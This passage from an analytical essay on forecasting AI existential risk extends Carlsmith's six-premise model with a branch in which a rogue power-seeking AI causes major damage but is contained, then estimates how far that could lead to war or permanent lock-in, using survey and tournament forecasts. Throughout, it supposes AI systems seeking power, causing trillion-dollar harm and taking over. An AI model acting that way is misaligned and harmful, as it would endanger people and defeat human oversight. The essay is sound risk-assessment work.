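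The 0.85 figure doesn't measure how much risk prevention would remove. Preventing the episode would remove 1.5 points of risk if the crisis continued, but only 0.2 points if diplomats were about to end the crisis anyway. Because of how *r* is defined, an estimate of it should also use the removal effect. If a fifth of episodes coincided with a crisis and the rest didn't, and no episode ever prevented a catastrophe, *r* would be 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.46 percent.

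A Shapley split also needs a risk estimate for every combination of causes, which means 4 estimates for two causes and 32 for five. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* uses data on 1,306 patients to split an effect on liver disease among five features of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood sugar and a large waist. None of the five shares was clearly different from zero, and the researchers treat the ranking of the shares as purely descriptive. A forecaster splitting existential risk five ways would have to guess all 32 numbers, with no observed cases to estimate them from.

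Another assumption in the worked case is that the crisis would have happened with or without the episode. If the episode caused the crisis, removing it would remove both, and the risk would fall from 2 to 0.1 percent, a cut of 95 percent instead of 75. If the crisis had an even chance of happening anyway, the average risk without the episode would be 0.3 percent, a cut of 85 percent. So before dividing the risk between an AI episode and a war scare, a forecaster has to judge how likely the episode was to have caused the scare.

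## How much probability the indirect pathways add

Once the overlaps are gone, the contained branch adds one product to a six-premise estimate, the probability of the branch multiplied by *r*. Carlsmith's 2021 credences give the branch 8.1 percent and direct takeover 5.1 percent, which leads to these totals:

| *r* | Added by the contained branch | Total with direct takeover | Indirect share of the total |
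|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 5.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.41 points | 5.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.81 points | 5.9% | 14% |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 7.2% | 28% |
| 100% | 8.1 points | 13.2% | 61% |

The last row shows the most the branch can add, 8.1 points, which would require every contained episode to cause an existential catastrophe.

The chains for war and lock-in point to the top of this table or above it. Their central values are 0.045 percent for war and 0.46 percent for lock-in, so *r* is about 0.5 percent and the branch adds 0.04 points. Those chains contain a lot of guesswork, and a forecaster can test them by setting every varied input to its most optimistic or most pessimistic value at the same time:

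| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and unrecovered collapse | under 0.001% | 0.045% | 1.1% |
| Lock-in | 0.01% | 0.46% | 7.1% |
| *r* | 0.01% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Added to the total | 0.001 points | 0.04 points | 0.7 points |

The pessimistic column assumes a lot of bad luck. An episode adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war and 15 points to the chance of emergency control over AI. Of the wars, 30 percent escalate, and 30 percent of those end in permanent loss. Half of the emergency governments last, and 90 percent of those that last are bad enough to count, so emergency governments contribute 6.75 points to *r*. Adding divided power and bans, at their values from the broad view in the lock-in estimate, brings the lock-in figure to 7.1 percent. Even with these assumptions, *r* is below the 10 percent used in most of the earlier examples and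 the 12 to 25 percent needed to account for all of Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two.

The column is still not an upper limit, because the two chains omit some routes. A pathogen might escape from a laboratory that lost power, engineers might fail to restart a grid, or terrorists might use an escaped copy of the system. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely any of these would be after a contained episode.

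An addition of less than 1 point is small compared with the uncertainty in the premises. Carlsmith remarks that small differences are "in the noise anyway", and his central figure moves by several points with his mood. But the addition is small mainly because the chance of a contained episode is only 8.1 percent. For a government that has just shut down a rogue system, that chance is now 100 percent, so the risk it faces is *r*. If *r* were 1 percent, the risk would be ten times the existential risk that Ord assigns to nuclear war over a century.

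### If takeover would usually fail

Premise 5 determines how the probability of trillion-dollar damage splits between takeover and containment. The next table varies Premise 5 and holds the other premises at their 2021 values.

| Credence in premise 5 | Direct | Indirect, *r* = 1% | Indirect, *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.3% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
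| 10% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

If *r* is 10 percent, the indirect risk is less than a sixth of the direct risk at Carlsmith's credence of 40 percent, nearly equal to it at a credence of 10 percent, and about twice as large at 5 percent. The contained branch therefore matters most to people who think an AI takeover would fail.

Most of that change comes from the direct column. Lowering premise 5 from 40 to 5 percent cuts the direct risk by seven-eighths but raises the indirect risk by only about 60 percent, since the branch can never be larger than the 13.5 percent chance of trillion-dollar damage. Scepticism about takeover therefore lowers the total risk, but by less than in the six-premise calculation. For example, lowering premise 5 from 40 to 10 percent cuts the direct risk by three-quarters, while the total risk, with an *r* of 10 percent, falls from 5.9 to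 2.5 percent, a cut of 58 percent.

The two kinds of risk are equal when the credence is *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.95), assuming that premise 6 stays at 95 percent. This is 9.5 percent when *r* is 10 percent. When *r* is 1 percent, it is about 1 percent, so a forecaster who accepts something like the central chains must be almost certain that takeover would fail for the indirect pathways to matter as much as the direct one.

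A person's reason for doubting takeover should also affect *r*. Someone may give premise 5 a credence of 10 percent because they expect AI systems to be too weak to do much more than a trillion dollars of damage. They should then expect mostly modest contained episodes and have a low *r*. Someone else may give the same 10 percent because they expect humans to win a long and destructive fight, with large parts of the internet switched off and armies on alert. They should expect far worse episodes and have a higher *r*. It may therefore be more realistic to read across a single row of the table, using both people's values, than to read down one column.

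### Bringing premise 1 up to date

Carlsmith made his 65 percent forecast for premise 1 in 2021, before any current AI system existed, and he invites readers to substitute their own. Later forecasts are mostly higher. A group of superforecasters gave the premise 80 percent in May 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

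The simplest test is to set premise 1 to 100 percent, as if people were certain to be able to build such systems by 2070:

| | Premise 1 at 65% | Premise 1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Contained branch | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct risk | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Indirect risk, *r* = 1% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Indirect risk, *r* = 10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Everything grows by the same factor of 1.54, so the balance between the two pathways doesn't change.

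The evidence for revising this premise also bears on the others, so revising it alone would be odd. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20 percent chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which makes that less likely. His 40 percent for premise 3 takes into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but researchers will have had far less time if the systems arrive in the 2030s. Raising premise 2 to 90 percent and premise 3 to 50 percent, with premise 1 still at 100 percent, gives a contained branch of 17.6 percent and a direct risk of 11.1 percent.

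Premises 4 and 5 are harder to adjust. Fast progress leaves less time to respond to warnings, which argues for higher credences in both. But if many small failures occur in the late 2020s, governments might regulate before a large one. Higher credences in both premises would raise the direct risk, but they could enlarge or shrink the contained branch, since a higher credence in premise 4 enlarges it and a higher credence in premise 5 shrinks it.

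### What the superforecasters' medians imply

The superforecasters who reviewed the six premises are the best test of the claim about premise 5, because they doubted takeover so strongly. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected their answers. They first forecast alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and updated for the last time in May 2023. Their medians, beside the 2021 credences, were:

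| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Without intermediate rounding, these medians give the contained branch a probability of 9.9 percent and direct catastrophe 0.21 percent. The direct and indirect risks are equal when *r* is only 2.1 percent. When *r* is 10 percent, the indirect risk is about 1 percent, almost five times the direct risk.

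But a forecaster who uses those medians needs a value of *r* that is consistent with them. A credence of 40 percent in premise 6 suggests that many of the superforecasters would not call permanent rule by AI systems an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics, and anyone who rejects it on ethical grounds should be at least as reluctant to call a permanent human dictatorship an existential catastrophe. The strict view in the lock-in estimate, which gives 0.11 percent from lock-in, therefore fits these forecasters better. Adding 0.02 percent from war, the tournament-based figure with an allowance for collapse, gives an *r* of about 0.13 percent. The contained branch then adds 0.013 percentage points, or about a sixteenth of the direct risk.

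The superforecasters estimated a 1 percent probability that all six premises are true, five times the 0.2 percent produced by multiplying their medians for the separate premises. On the narrow reading, indirect pathways don't explain this gap, because a question about all six premises being true excludes them. Medians of separate questions often don't multiply to the median of the combined question, and the multiple-stage fallacy may also have lowered the product.

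The answer to a supplementary question was a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from "out-of-control AGI", assuming that AGI exists by 2070. That wording could include a war that began with an AI system out of control, and it is unclear whether a system that people later shut down counts.

### A survey that asked about war

Only one of the surveys compared here asked people to divide existential risk from AI among named scenarios. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

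Three of the five involve misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems that training has made influence-seeking fail together and leave humans extinct or powerless. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The remaining two are misuse and war. The war scenario is

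- a war between humans that developments in AI have made worse
- in which the final cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons
- and which would not have been a catastrophe without those developments.

This includes indirect pathways through war, but also many wars unrelated to a contained episode, such as one that starts because AI has made submarines easier to find.

The median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for other scenarios was 20 percent. The median respondent's total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50 percent. These researchers therefore rated war about a fifth to a quarter as likely as misaligned AI. Applying that ratio to the 5.1 percent direct estimate gives 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points of existential risk from AI-related war. If contained episodes started all of those wars, the war part of *r* would be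 13 to 16 percent. If they started one in ten, it would be about 1.3 to 1.6 percent, which is still around 30 times the central value from the chain.

This is the best evidence that the chain for war is too optimistic, but it isn't strong. The median respondent's confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. The ratio also depends on medians from different people and on a share (one in ten) that is a guess, and the answers are six years old.

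The breadth of the survey's definition adds another difficulty. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* quotes it as defining an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition explicitly includes cases where AI is only a risk factor, and cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently short of its potential. Lock-in easily fits this definition, and so does a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. One of the survey's creators confirmed that they meant to include such wars, but conceded that respondents may not have understood this.

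Another reader inferred from the medians that improving cooperation between states is only about half as important as work on alignment. Clarke doubted that the medians supported this, because the scenarios overlap and some kinds of cooperation would make both misalignment and war less likely. The same objection applies to using the ratio for *r*, since the same race between states may cause both war and takeover.

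No later survey has replaced this one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that the field lacks data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction

Other studies estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is without dividing it by scenario. The most recent is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and results of a question answered by 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks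 in April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Participants in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast catastrophe and extinction separately, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports the medians for AI.

| Study | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction or similar | Are indirect pathways included? |
|---|---|---|---|
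| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, median expert, by 2100 | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow | No figure | Unclear |
| AI researchers, 2023, no date given in the question | No figure | 5% (mean 16.2%) | Unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, by 2100 | No figure | 20% worried group, 0.12% sceptics | War and collapse unclear, lock-in excluded |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022, by 2100 | 12% specialists, 2% superforecasters | 3% specialists, 0.4% superforecasters | Unclear |

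The 2026 study describes the same question in two ways, as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and as an "AI-related" one. A nuclear war after a failed takeover is AI-related but may not be directly caused by AI. The panel's written reasons show that this distinction affects the forecasts. Forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who attributed a smaller share to AI treated the other routes as separate. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes 67 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, and some of that share may reflect whether people count wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes.

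The 10 and 2 percent can't be averaged into one forecast either. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that, in an earlier round, the same panel estimated what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the description that fits best, not the probability of rapid progress.

Two other results from the 2026 study are relevant to *r*. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Panellists mostly expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for premise 4, which requires power-seeking and ten times the damage. The median expert also gave about a 25 percent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. This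 matters for estimates of lock-in because, if so many governments might become authoritarian without any contained episode, an episode may be responsible for only part of the emergency rule that follows it.

The 2023 question asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The word "causing" leaves unclear how many steps may lie between the advance and the outcome. A dictatorship that uses AI to rule forever might count as disempowerment, but a respondent thinking of hostile machines would leave it out.

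The adversarial collaboration counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. It defined collapse as world output staying below 1 trillion dollars a year, or the population staying below 1 million, for at least a million years, so permanent tyranny over a rich and populous world didn't count. The sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 1 in 800. But when asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and large falls in population, they gave a median of 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. Most of the outcomes behind the 30 percent needn't be permanent, so it is weak evidence about the size of *r*. It does suggest that people with a low credence in AI takeover are often seriously worried about other harms.

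Dividing the tournament's extinction figures by its catastrophe figures gives a value for *r* that is far too high. The result is 25 percent (3 ÷ 12) from the specialists' medians and about 20 percent from the superforecasters'. These figures cover every AI catastrophe, including those in which AI systems win and then kill the survivors, whereas *r* is about episodes in which the systems lost, and a trillion-dollar episode may kill nobody. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) quotes forecasts from the website Metaculus in May 2023 that have the same problem. They give a 68 percent chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, kills at least 95 percent of people.

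*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's guesses of 22 percent for an AI takeover and more than twice that for humanity irreversibly messing up its future. The gap could include misuse, war, bad governments and contained episodes, but he doesn't divide it further. None of these sources gives a value for *r*, and only the 2020 survey plainly includes the indirect pathways.

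### A model entry for a report

A forecaster who includes the contained branch should show its parts so that readers can replace any of them. The entry below uses Carlsmith's 2021 credences and the chains for war and lock-in. It adds 0.5 percent, with a range from zero to 2 percent, for the routes those chains omit. The 0.5 percent is a guess, but omitting it would amount to guessing zero. The ranges come from setting all the inputs to their optimistic values or all to their pessimistic values, so they overstate a forecaster's uncertainty about *r* if the inputs are independent.

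| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading of premise 5 | Narrow. True only if AI systems themselves take or destroy humanity's power |
| Deadline | The AI episode and the resulting war or political takeover begin by 2070. Permanence is a forecast about what follows |
| Direct risk | 5.1% |
| Size of the contained branch | 8.1% |
| *r* from war and unrecovered collapse | 0.045% (range 0 to 1.1%) |
| *r* from lock-in | 0.46% (range 0.01 to 7.1%), on the middle view of which orders are bad enough |
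| *r* from other routes | 0.5% (range 0 to 2%) |
| Total *r* | 1% (range 0.01 to 10%) |
| Added by the contained branch | 0.08 points (range 0.001 to 0.8) |
| Overlap rule | Count each catastrophe once, by its final outcome. Direct takeovers come first, including takeovers after an earlier contained episode. Estimates of misuse or nuclear risk in the same table leave out the cases counted here |
| Lessons learned | Already in premise 5, so not subtracted again |
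| Left out | Catastrophes in which one of premises 1 to 4 is false, such as a war that a small AI incident starts |
| Total | 5.2% (range 5.1 to 5.9% with the premises fixed, and about 1 to 40% for the direct risk alone when they vary) |
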